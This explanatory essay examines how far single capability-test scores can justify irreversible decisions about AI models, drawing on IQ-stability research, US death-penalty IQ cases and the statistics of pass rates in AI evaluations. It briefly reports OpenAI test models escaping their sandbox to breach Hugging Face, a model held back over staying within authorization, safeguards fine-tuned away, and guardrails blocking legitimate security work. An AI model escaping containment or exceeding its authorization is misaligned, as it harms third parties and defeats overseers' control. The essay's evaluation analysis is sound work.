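# Using one-time capability tests to justify irreversible decisions about AI systems

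## Which decisions about AI systems are permanent, and what a single test measures

Companies that build AI models test them before deciding what to do with them. A capability test gives a model a series of tasks and turns the results into a score, which a release committee, a regulator or a customer choosing between products then uses to make a decision. Capability means what a system can do with suitable instructions, tools and effort. Most decisions based on these scores can be corrected later, but a few are irreversible, meaning that their effects are impossible or impractical to undo. A developer who justifies an irreversible decision with a one-time test is relying on a single assessment, made on one date and in one set-up, for a decision that nobody can later correct.

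Suppose a developer has just finished training a model and must decide whether to publish its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It has one set of test results, and the scores fall below the level at which it would call the model dangerous in biology or hacking. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, reuse, modify or adapt it.

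DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for downloadable models, published a policy on releasing model weights in December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will compare each model with existing ones and assign it to one of three tiers in each area of risk. At the highest tier, it will not publish weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) adds that approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website or API (which lets other programs use the model) does not authorise publishing its weights.

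### How reversible each decision is

A developer that finds a hazard in a closed model, one whose weights it has kept, can patch the model or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with open weights, which spread quickly and irreversibly. Users can easily disable any filter that ships with the weights, and people have already fine-tuned (trained further) thousands of open-weight text models specifically to remove their safeguards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave irreversibility as a reason for delaying the company's open-weight model, later released as gpt-oss. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". His colleague Aidan Clark wrote that the model "can't be deprecated", meaning withdrawn from service, according to The Decoder's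 *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

A release is much easier to reverse when the company serves the model through its own interface, although the company can't take back answers that users have already read. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, another large developer, to suspend access to its Fable and Mythos models over national security risks, then lifted the curbs less than three weeks later (Nair, 2026, *OpenAI to release new frontier AI model*). A company that runs the model itself can also ban individual users, as Anthropic did when it found accounts misusing Claude, its main line of models, in ways that could have supported biological weapons development (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

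*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes intermediate options, including gated or researcher-only access and staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step and monitors uptake at each step. The developer can reverse these steps only until someone outside the organization has the model files.

Agents, which are models that act through software tools, raise a different difficulty because a system's owner can cancel an agent's password in seconds but may be unable to restore what the agent deleted or retrieve what it sent. Agents can also do damage during testing, before anyone decides to deploy them. In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

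| Decision | How reversible it is | What stays done |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | Irreversible: copies exist outside the developer's control | All later use and modification of the copies |
| Serving a model through the company's own interface | Largely reversible: the company can patch, restrict or withdraw it | Harm done before the withdrawal |
| Giving an agent access to real systems | The access is reversible; the agent's actions often are not | Lost data, sent messages, disclosed secrets |
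| Choosing one model among several | Reversible at the cost of switching, while the others still exist | Money and work invested in the choice |
| Retiring a model | Reversible while the owner keeps the weights and can run them | Interruption for people who relied on it |
| Deleting every copy of the weights | Irreversible | Loss of that exact model |
| Dropping a safeguard because a test "ruled out" a capability | Reversible on a hosted model; not on copies already published without it | Whatever happened while the safeguard was off |

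The lower rows of the table get less attention than the first, and some of the decisions in them become permanent when combined. A company that picks the best of four candidate models can revisit that choice next month, unless it deletes the other three to clear storage. Training a replacement for a deleted model would cost a large part of the original budget and would not normally reproduce the same weights. Keeping the files preserves what economists call option value, the value of leaving a choice open until more is known.

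### From a set of tasks to a decision

A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone break into computer systems starts with a set of tasks. Capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to exploit a planted weakness in a program to find a hidden string of text, are a common choice. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) took its challenges from public competitions and sorted them by difficulty, from high-school to professional level. Such tasks stand in for real attacks, but a model's performance on them doesn't measure how well they do so.

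The developer then has to specify exactly what it is testing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the identity of the system (its name, its version and whether it has had extra training) from the conditions under which it works, such as its settings, its tools and how much text it may generate. Many of these conditions are set in the harness, the software around a model in a test that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, better tools, more computing or further training.

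A model's score on a capability test can depend heavily on how the evaluators count attempts. Suppose a model solves a given challenge on one attempt in five. If the evaluators average over attempts, its score is 20%. If they allow ten independent attempts and count the challenge as solved when any of them works, the chance of success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes a user who tries once, and the second describes an attacker who can try ten times and tell when an attempt has worked.

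Scoring is simple when the answer is a hidden string that a program can check. Written answers need a human or machine grader. Carro and colleagues advise against using a grader from the same family as the tested model, since models tend to favour their own output. The evaluators reduce the graded answers to a number and usually compare it with a baseline, such as the performance of human experts or earlier models.

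Companies then compare that number with a threshold, a level of capability fixed in advance above which a decision or a safeguard changes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies use thresholds in different ways. Some withhold a model or stop developing it if it crosses a threshold. Others set a series of thresholds, each of which requires specific security measures. In either case, people make the final decision, and they normally consider more than the score. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI also considers who might misuse the model and which safeguards are available.

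### How far one score can be off

Psychologists and educational testers worked out the basic vocabulary for this long before anyone tested language models. Reliability is how closely a measurement agrees with itself on repetition. Classical test theory treats every observed score as a true score plus an error, where the true score is simply the average that the same person would reach over a very large number of sittings. Reliability is then the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between the people tested. The remaining share, 1 − reliability, is error. Multiplying it by the total variance and taking the square root gives the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between an observed score and the true one:

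SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

Here SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread across the group. On a scale with an SD of 15, as is usual for IQ tests, a reliability of 0.96 gives 15 × √0.04 = 15 × 0.2 = 3 points.

An SEM of three points is small for many purposes, but it matters near a threshold. If the threshold is 130 and errors follow a normal curve, a person whose true score is exactly 130 will score 127 or lower on about 16% of sittings. Averaging several sittings reduces the error because independent errors partly cancel. The standard error of the average of k sittings is the SEM divided by √k, so with four sittings it falls to 1.5 points, and the same person's average will be 127 or lower only about 2% of the time.

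The formula needs some care when the test-taker is an AI model. The SD describes a group, so the same test's reliability comes out lower in a group of very similar models than in a varied one, even if each score is just as steady. Evaluators can measure the spread of a single model's scores more directly, in a way that is mostly not possible with people, by running the whole test many times, each time on a fresh copy with no memory of the earlier runs.

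All of this concerns random error, which raises a score on one run and lowers it on the next. Systematic error shifts every run in the same direction. Suppose a model could solve 60% of the challenges with a decent set of tools, but the harness lacks one of those tools, which lowers the score by 15 points. Over a hundred runs, the average will settle near 45%, with narrow error bars around the wrong number. The developer can't detect the gap from these results, only by changing the set-up. Repeating the same test in response to doubts about a low score therefore reduces the random error but not the systematic error.

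### What the score supports

Validity is how far a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A bathroom scale can give reliable readings that still don't support any conclusion about a person's height. The dominant view in educational measurement is that validity belongs to a proposed interpretation and use of scores, so calling a test valid makes sense only if you say for what. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies this view to AI and warns about chains of inference. One study may show that a model answers legal questions well, and another that lawyers catch most errors in drafts from a particular product. Even if both studies are sound, together they may not show that the product is safe to rely on, because they measured different things under different conditions.

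To conclude from a test score that publishing a model's weights is safe, a developer must predict how strangers will modify the model, what they will attempt with it, and what harm will follow. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) treats the first prediction as the developer's responsibility, saying that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should include tests of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. TechNode reports that DeepSeek's policy likewise requires testing candidate open-weight models without the protections of its hosted service. A score from the protected service could be good evidence for keeping that service available but poor evidence for publishing the weights.

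Much of the trouble comes from confusing what a system can do (its capability) with what it ordinarily does (its tendency). A test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests measures a tendency. Wallace and colleagues object that developers of open-weight models had used refusals to estimate possible harm, although a determined attacker can train the refusals away. On one set of biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it declined to answer, so the score did not measure what it knew.

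In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, the company told CBS News, it did not quite meet the bar for "staying within scope and authorization". That concern is about how the model tends to behave, which no capability score, high or low, could have settled.

It is also easier to establish through testing that a model can do a task than that it cannot. A success is fairly direct evidence of the ability, provided the model had not seen the answer beforehand. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it refused, ran out of budget or lacked a tool. A developer that publishes weights or drops a safeguard on grounds of safety needs to establish that the model cannot do the task.

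### Two ways to decide wrongly

A test gives a false negative when it puts a capability below the threshold but the capability is actually above it, and a false alarm when it makes the opposite error. A company that lowers the threshold will miss fewer dangerous models but hold back more harmless ones. It can reduce both errors together only by measuring capabilities better.

False negatives and false alarms harm different people. When a false negative leads a company to release a dangerous model, much of the harm falls on outsiders who had no say in the decision, such as the victims of a cyberattack. If the weights are public, the company cannot stop the harm even after it discovers the mistake. A false alarm costs the developer revenue and deprives users, researchers and defenders of a tool they could have used safely. Safeguards adopted out of caution can also block legitimate work. CBS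 News reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, guardrails on advanced closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so its staff turned to open-weight models. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies argued on similar grounds that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers.

A false alarm is the less serious mistake only while the model exists, because a company that wrongly holds a model back can then test it again and release it later. If the company deletes a harmless model because one test made it look dangerous, the false alarm is as final as any release. A false negative can also be permanent when the threshold marks usefulness instead of danger. If a capable model scores badly in a poor harness and the company discards it as inferior, its owner and potential users lose it without learning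 what it could do.

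## Ability tests of people: stability over the years and permanent decisions

Schools, clinics and courts have based lasting decisions about people on ability tests for about a century. Psychologists have retested some of those people, in a few cases almost eighty years later. AI models have not existed long enough for such studies, so the human studies are the best long-term evidence on how long a single score stays informative. Human brains grow and then age, which limits how far the findings apply to a model with fixed weights, but the arithmetic of scores and thresholds is the same.

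### How well people keep their rank

The longest follow-ups come from Scotland. In 1932, researchers gave 87,498 schoolchildren born in 1921 the Moray House Test No. 12, a group test made up mostly of verbal reasoning questions (*Cognitive Function in Childhood and Lifetime Cognitive Change*). They repeated the survey in 1947 with children born in 1936 and reached 70,805 of a possible 75,211 (*The Lothian Birth Cohort 1936*). Half a century later, a team in Edinburgh traced survivors living nearby and gave them the same test, with identical wording and time limits. *Effect sizes of APOE e4 on the same general cognitive ability test* (Deary, Harris and colleagues, 2025) follows the younger group to age 79 and the older group to 90.

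These studies usually report a test–retest correlation, which is 1 when everyone keeps exactly the same relative standing and 0 when the first scores are no guide to the second. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) cites correlations for the Scottish surveys of .67 over 59 years and .54 over 79 years. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in later scores that the earlier scores account for, which is about 45% over 59 years and 29% over 79. *Predicting and retrodicting intelligence between childhood and old age* (Deary and Brett, 2015) reports a higher correlation, .72, between an individually administered IQ test at age 11 and a reading test at age 77.

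These figures come only from people who lived long enough and were willing to be retested. Only 120 members of the older Edinburgh group took the test at 90. In the younger group, people who completed every later session had averaged 66.7 out of 76 at age 70, compared with 64.6 for everyone tested at that age. Losing lower scorers narrows the spread of ability in the sample, which usually lowers correlations, so the Scottish figures probably understate how stable people's ranks are in the whole population.

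Breit and colleagues pooled 205 longitudinal studies, with 87,408 participants and 1,288 test–retest correlations. For people aged 20 tested five years apart, the average correlation was .76. That average covers general intelligence and narrower abilities such as processing speed, and general intelligence was the most stable of them.

The older children are when first tested, the better their scores predict later ones. Rinaldi and Karmiloff-Smith (2017), in *Intelligence as a Developing Function*, report that scores at age 1 correlate .16 with scores at 17, rising to .44 for tests taken at three and a half, .67 at 6 and .77 at 8. Part of the reason is that very young children are hard to test. Infant tests mix motor with mental skills, and a two-year-old's result depends on sleep, temperament and how the child responds to the examiner. Small children also acquire basic skills at very different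 ages, so a low score at 3 may only reflect a late start. Unreliable tests can't be the whole explanation, because Breit and colleagues adjusted for reliability and still found that stability rose steeply through childhood and stayed high from late adolescence to late adulthood.

Correlations also fall as the interval between tests grows, although in the meta-analysis the decline flattened after about five years. Breit and colleagues take .80 as the minimum correlation for decisions about an individual. Children's scores reach it only above the age of 7 and over short intervals. They conclude that adults' scores meet it for more than five years. This seems inconsistent with their own average of .76 at age 20, unless the conclusion refers to older adults or to the more stable measures.

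### What a high correlation leaves open

A correlation describes a group, and it can be high while many individuals move a long way. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, if the group's average and spread stay the same, the typical size of an individual's change between two sittings is

SD of change = 15 × √(2 × (1 − r))

where r is the test–retest correlation. If the changes follow a normal curve, the formula also gives the share of people who move by 15 points or more, in either direction.

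| Correlation | SD of change | Share moving 15 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| .95 | 4.7 points | 0.2% |
| .90 | 6.7 points | 2.5% |
| .80 | 9.5 points | 11% |
| .76 (age 20, over five years) | 10.4 points | 15% |
| .67 (Scotland, over 59 years) | 12.2 points | 22% |
| .54 (Scotland, over 79 years) | 14.4 points | 30% |

Results from real samples roughly match the formula. Rinaldi and Karmiloff-Smith cite a study that retested children and adolescents after two years and found a correlation of .81 between the two sets of scores. Scores changed by nine points or more for 25% of participants, compared with the formula's prediction of about a third.

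Breit, Scherrer and Preckel (2021), in *Temporal stability and change in manifest intelligence scores*, measure stability in four ways because a single coefficient leaves out so much. They applied all four to 114 pupils, aged about 14, in the gifted track of a German grammar school. The pupils took the same intelligence test twice, six months apart.

Mean-level change is the change in the group's average. These pupils' average rose from 116.7 to 125.5, a gain of 8.8 points. IQ scores are standardised by age, so being six months older should not raise them. Practice normally does, but the expected gain from a second sitting is about 4.5 points in a year, roughly half of what these pupils gained. In general, Breit and colleagues suggest, a gain well above what is expected may mean that people remembered the items, had become used to the test, or had really improved in ability because of something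 that happened between the tests.

The test–retest correlation, which measures rank-order stability, was .85, or .93 after correction for the narrow range of ability in a gifted class. The rise in the average did not affect the correlation, since adding the same number of points to everyone's score does not change their order.

Individual-level change concerns one person at a time: did this pupil's score move by more than measurement error would explain? One version of the calculation starts from the standard error of the difference between two scores, where SD₁ and SD₂ are the spreads at the two sittings:

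SE of the difference = √((SD₁² + SD₂²) × (1 − r))

With this group's spreads of about 10 points and its correlation of .85, the result is 5.4 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% limit of about 10.5. The researchers moved each second score part of the way back towards the first average to allow for practice, but 30% of the pupils still exceeded the limit, all of them with higher scores than before.

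Ipsative continuity is the stability of a person's own pattern of strengths and weaknesses. One pupil's processing speed score was 9 points below the pupil's general score in the first test and 15 points below it in the second. A gap had to be about 12 points to count as significant, so the pupil had a "weakness" only in the second test. Across the group, the two sets of labels showed only fair agreement, with a median of about .3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

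A school that admits the best twenty applicants needs stable ranks, but one that admits everyone above 130 needs stable scores, as does an AI developer that compares a model with a fixed threshold. If the German pupils' scores followed a normal curve, about 9% of them would have scored above 130 on the first test and about 32% on the second, even though their order had barely changed.

### People tested many times

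Testing someone twice can show that their score has changed but reveals little about how it varied in between. In *Instability in longitudinal childhood IQ scores of Guatemalan high SES individuals*, Mansukoski, Hogervorst and colleagues (2019) analysed repeated IQ tests that 42 former pupils of an expensive private school in Guatemala City had taken between the ages of 5 and 17. The gap between a person's highest and lowest score averaged 15.2 points. It was at least 15 points, or one standard deviation, for 59.5% of the group, and 40 points for one person.

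The 59.5% is based on the range between each child's highest and lowest scores, so a child who scored 100, then 115, then 100 again would count even though the change did not last. This range also tends to widen with each extra test, even if ability stays fixed. If someone takes four tests, each with an independent error of 3 points, their highest and lowest scores will differ by about 6 points on average by chance, which still leaves most of the 15 points unexplained. The children took five different tests as they grew up, and most pairs of these tests correlated weakly, one of them at .01, which suggests that they measured partly different things or measured them badly. Mansukoski and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they note that 58% of the 222 children in a much older Californian study, the Berkeley Guidance Study, had fluctuated by more than 15 points, so the result is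 probably not peculiar to one school.

The researchers also tested the same 42 people between the ages of 64 and 76, using a two-minute reasoning test. Scores on this test were almost unrelated to the first recorded childhood score (a correlation of .09). The correlation was .35 with the average of all a person's childhood scores and .49 with the last one. These numbers are rough because the sample was small and the test was short. They still fit the larger studies, since the last score came from an older child and the average had less error in it.

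Adults' scores are steadier, but less so than their correlations suggest. In *Longitudinal Stability of Intellectual Functioning in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Prigge, Bigler and colleagues (2021) studied 119 people with autism and 128 without it. They recruited participants in overlapping age groups that together covered age 3 to the mid-forties, so few people had data for the whole span. All had a nonverbal IQ of 70 or higher at least once, and nearly all were male. In the autism group, average IQ started low and rose through childhood into young adulthood.

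Fifty of the participants with autism took a full adult IQ test more than once after age 16, on average 7.6 years apart. Agreement between each person's scores was .91, where 1 means identical scores. But only 33% of the fifty had all their scores inside the test's published 95% interval around their first score or, for people with three or more scores, the middle one. Agreement can be high despite these shifts because IQs in the autism group ranged from below 85 to the top of the scale, so a change of eight or ten points in one person barely affects how people rank.

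The 95% interval is a strict standard for this purpose because it allows for the error in one score, while a comparison of two scores contains the error of both. About 17% of people whose ability had not changed would still land outside it on a single retest, far below the observed two thirds. It is unclear whether autism has anything to do with the higher rate, because only two people in the comparison group had repeated the full test. Prigge and colleagues could compare the groups on processing speed, and there people with and without autism fell inside the interval about equally often.

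### Placing pupils by a score

Schools use ability tests to place pupils in tracks, special education and gifted programmes. Breit and colleagues note in their meta-analysis that all these uses assume ability will stay stable for as long as the decision is in effect. Psychologists have suggested a retest correlation of at least .80, or even .90, for such placements. According to the study of the German pupils, a correlation of .80 means a margin of error of about 13 IQ points either way, and .90 means about 9.

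Margins like these matter a great deal at a high cut-off. Suppose a gifted programme admits every child who scores 130 or more, which about 2% of children do, and the correlation between two sittings is .80. Only about 43% of the admitted children would qualify again at a second sitting. At a correlation of .90, about 59% would. If the average stays the same, then for every admitted child who no longer qualifies, a child whom the programme turned away would qualify the second time. Most of these children are close to the cut-off, so the mistakes are small in points, but they still determine who is admitted.

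A school can reverse a placement after testing a child again the next year, but it can't give back the year already spent. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint publication of three American professional associations, advises schools to consider other relevant information besides a single test score before they make any decision that has a major impact on a student.

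### A cut-off score in death-penalty law

An execution is irreversible, and in the United States it can depend in part on an IQ score. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability, and left the states to decide how to identify them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) lists the three clinical criteria the Court referred to: intellectual functioning significantly below average, significant limitations in everyday skills such as communication and self-care (adaptive functioning), and onset before the age of 18. Alabama, like several other states, defined the first criterion as an IQ of 70 or below.

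Florida went further and refused to hear any other evidence of disability from a prisoner who scored above 70. One Florida prisoner, Hall, had seven admissible scores, all between 71 and 80. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Court struck the rule down because it treated the score as conclusive when experts would have looked at other evidence, and because it ignored the score's standard error of measurement.

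*Moore v. Texas* (2017) applied the same reasoning to a prisoner with scores of 74 and 78. Allowing for error, the score of 74 meant a range of 69 to 79. Because the lower end was below 70, the Texas court had to consider how the man functioned in daily life. It had discounted the lower end because it thought he was probably depressed and making little effort during the test. The Supreme Court replied that extra sources of imprecision cannot narrow the error range. Under these two decisions, a court must look at more evidence when a score is near the cut-off.

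Neither decision explained how to treat several scores from the same person. The Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) was supposed to do so. Joseph Clifton Smith, whom an Alabama court had sentenced to death for a murder, had scored 75 and 74 on two tests at school and 72 on a test for his sentencing. Years later, for a federal hearing, he scored 74 on a test by the state's expert and 78 on one by his own. The federal trial judge called it a close case, examined Smith's school records and everyday abilities, and found that he was intellectually disabled. An appeals court agreed, saying it had considered the scores "holistically".

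The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether and how courts may consider the cumulative effect of multiple scores. On 21 May 2026, it voted five to four to dismiss the case as one it should not have taken, without answering the question. The appeals court's ruling for Smith therefore stands.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, defended the dismissal. Alabama, Smith and the federal government all agreed that the Constitution prescribes no single formula. None of the three experts at the hearing had calculated an average, a median or a composite, and nobody had asked the lower courts to require one. She also saw no pressing need for a rule, because Smith's lawyers had found only 43 cases with multiple scores in the twelve years since *Hall*. On how to interpret multiple scores, she cited an American Psychological Association handbook, which suggests that clinicians look at the 95%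 interval of each score and then interpret the whole set with clinical judgement.

Justice Alito wrote the main dissent, which Justices Thomas and Gorsuch joined in full and Chief Justice Roberts in part. He argued that lower courts were confused and needed workable rules. Without them, he warned, these hearings would become battles of experts, and a prisoner's life would depend on which expert the judge believed. He also thought the trial judge had got the psychology and the statistics wrong. He argued that a person's higher scores probably indicate ability better than the lower ones, and that the judge had let evidence about daily life lower his estimate of Smith's IQ. Sotomayor replied that the judge had accepted the full error range of every score without deflating any. She added that one of the methods Alito found reasonable was an expert's own judgement of where the scores centre, which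 would not end the battles of experts.

Alito's complaint has some merit. Five scores contain more information than one, and asking a judge to be "holistic" doesn't explain how to use it. But any formula for combining scores would depend on assumptions about the tests, and Smith's scores show how much the result can depend on those assumptions.

### Combining Smith's five scores

Alabama suggested several acceptable methods. The table applies them to Smith. It also applies the reading most favourable to him, which the appeals court said could never decide a case by itself.

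| Method | Result for Smith |
|---|---|
| Highest score only | 78 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Median | 74 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at .9 | 73.5 |
| Overlap of the three error ranges given in court | 72 to 75 |
| Lowest score, less one standard error | 69 |

If each of the five tests has an independent error of 3 points, their average of 74.6 has a standard error of 3/√5, or 1.34 points. The 95% interval is then about 72.0 to 77.2, which excludes 70. Smith had to prove his disability by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), so a court that looked only at the average would have rejected his claim.

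A composite score rests on a different idea. Scoring about 75 on one test is unusual, and scoring about 75 on five tests is more unusual still, because most people who do badly on one do somewhat better on another. The composite expresses how rare the whole set is. With k tests that all correlate with one another at r, the formula is

composite = 100 + (sum of the deviations from 100) / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

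Smith's deviations are −25, −26, −28, −22 and −26, which add up to −127. With r = .9, we divide this sum by √(5 + 20 × .9) = √23, or about 4.80, to get −26.5, so the composite is 100 − 26.5 = 73.5.

The result depends heavily on r. At .76, the meta-analysis's average correlation over five years at age 20, Smith's composite falls to 71.7. At .65 it is 70.1, practically on the cut-off. His tests ran from his schooldays to middle age, so .9 looks high, given that the Scottish correlation over 59 years was .67. A judge would have to choose a value for r, and that choice could move Smith's composite from safely above the cut-off to almost on it.

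Sotomayor countered Alito's preference for the higher scores by citing the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, which holds that when several scores cluster far below 100, the true score is probably lower still. The composite illustrates this. The association attributes the effect to regression to the mean, which is confusing because regression to the mean works the other way in classical test theory. A very low score is partly bad luck on average, so the best estimate of the true score is slightly closer to 100. For a single 72 on a test with a reliability of .96, that estimate is about 73. The composite comes out lower because it puts the combined result back on a scale with a standard deviation of 15, whereas averages of several tests naturally vary less than that.

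The overlap method is also flawed here because the range for the 72 covers one standard error on either side, while the ranges for the state's 74 and the 78 are 95% intervals. With two standard errors around the 72, the overlap widens to 72–78.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

The narrow interval around Smith's average depends on the five errors being independent. In *Hall* the Court had already recognised that scores might share a systematic error, because the test is flawed or because examiners consistently give it in a flawed way.

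Suppose each score's 3-point error combines a component that all five tests share, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and one that is independent from test to test. The variances must add up to 9, so the independent component has a variance of 9 − 4 = 5. Averaging five scores divides that variance by five but doesn't reduce the shared variance of 4. The standard error of the average is therefore √(4 + 1), or 2.24 points instead of 1.34, and the 95% interval runs from about 70.2 to 79.0. Even with a hundred tests, the standard error would stay just above 2 points.

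Outdated norms are a likely source of shared error. Norms are the reference sample's results, which examiners use to convert a raw score into an IQ, and they become outdated when the population's performance changes. Among the Scots whom the Edinburgh team later traced, those born in 1936 had scored 2.7 raw points higher at age 11 than those born in 1921, which roughly matches the difference between the two national surveys. That is about 3 IQ points in fifteen years, so an examiner who used the 1932 norms in 1947 would have scored a child about 3 points too high. If all five of Smith's scores were inflated by that much, correcting them would lower his average to 71.6 and the interval to about 69.0 to 74.2, without changing how closely the scores agree with one another.

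Practice can't raise a person's first score, but it may raise later ones, as it probably did for the German pupils, and the effect may grow with further sittings. If practice had added 4 points to one of the two scores from Smith's federal hearing, the average of his five scores would be 0.8 points too high.

Averaging also assumes that there is one true score. Smith was tested as a schoolboy, while awaiting sentence, and in prison many years later, and the long-term studies give good reason to expect some real change over such a period. An average of all five scores does not describe his ability exactly at any of those times.

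An examiner can correct for old norms, if their age is known, and can use a test the person has not taken before. To address the remaining error, the courts in *Hall*, *Moore* and *Smith* also looked at school records, relatives' accounts and whether the man could manage the ordinary tasks of adult life. This evidence has errors too, and the experts in Smith's case disagreed about it, but those errors do not come from the IQ test.

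## Repeated tests of the same AI model

An AI model can take the same test five times in one afternoon and produce five useful scores, because each run starts from a fresh copy with no memory of earlier runs. Joseph Smith could not have done this with an IQ test, because he would have remembered the questions.

Scores vary for four main reasons. Any test contains only some of the questions it could have included. The model writes its answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The wording of the instructions also affects its answers. If no program can check an answer, the score depends on the judge, which is often another language model.

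### The error in a pass rate

Suppose a model solves 42 of 100 tasks and the developer's threshold is 50%. If the tasks are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, and each result is independent of the others, the standard error of the pass rate is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. Here that is √(0.42 × 0.58/100), or 4.9 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of about 32% to 52%. The threshold lies inside it, so the developer can't be confident that the model's true rate is below 50%. A 42% pass rate on about 150 tasks would just exclude 50%. Halving the interval takes four times as many tasks.

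The formula breaks down when a model solves nothing. With p = 0 it gives a standard error of zero, as if a few failures proved that the model could never succeed. This matters for release decisions because a developer testing for a dangerous capability is hoping to see no successes at all. A better calculation starts from the chance of n failures in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true success rate is p. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

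p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Highest true success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A model that fails 20 times out of 20 may still have a true success rate of up to about 14%. If its true rate is 1%, it will fail all 20 attempts in 82% of such tests.

The risk from a 1% success rate depends on how often an attacker can try. Someone who makes 300 independent attempts at that rate has a 95% chance of at least one success. To rule out such a rate, evaluators need about as many attempts as the attacker could make. That is practical for short puzzles, but often not for tasks that take a model many hours.

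### Ten attempts at a simulated network attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

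The standard-error formula is inaccurate with so few attempts, but we can calculate a 95% confidence interval directly from the binomial distribution. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is about 7% to 65%. The lower end is the true success rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint solved the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. That gives an interval of about 26% to 88%, which overlaps a great deal with the earlier checkpoint's interval. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate and their nine successes were distributed at random among the twenty attempts, a gap of three or more would appear about 37%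 of the time.

AISI regards the newer checkpoint as stronger and is probably right, but the main evidence comes from other results. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions people who consider GPT-5.5 on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The matching scores of 3 out of 10 on The Last Ones fit that view, but they also fit a large difference in either direction.

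The width of these intervals matters more for some decisions than for others. Three complete takeovers establish that the model can do this under AISI's conditions, but not whether it succeeds more than half the time. If the true success rate is 30%, an evaluator who ran only one attempt would have had a 70% chance of seeing a failure. The chance of every attempt failing would have been 34% with three attempts and about 3% with ten.

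### Separating the questions from the answers

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the error in a score into two parts. Let each question i have its own probability pᵢ that the model will answer it correctly. Then, for answers that are simply right or wrong,

p(1 − p) = variance of the pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term, question noise, comes from the choice of questions, since some are easier for the model than others. The second, answer noise, comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Wang calls these data noise and prediction noise.

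Suppose a model takes two tests. On the first, it always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. On the second, it has a 50% chance of solving each question. It scores about 50% on both, and the basic formula gives both the same standard error. But if we repeat the tests, the first score will stay the same, while the second will vary. Someone who judged the first test by its repeated runs would conclude that its score had no error, although a different set of questions could easily have produced 45% or 55%.

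If evaluators run all n questions K times and average the results, the standard error becomes

SE = √((question variance + answer variance/K)/n)

Suppose a test has 100 questions, a question variance of 0.15 and an answer variance of 0.10. The standard error is 5.0 points for one run and 4.0 points for the average of ten runs. Even an unlimited number of runs would leave a standard error of 3.9 points, which only more questions can reduce.

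Wang makes one exception: question noise doesn't matter when people care about a specific set of questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public. Dangerous-capability tests are rarely like that. AISI's ten attempts all took place on the same simulated network, so the intervals of 7–65% and 26–88% describe the model's chances on that network alone and don't account for other networks being easier or harder.

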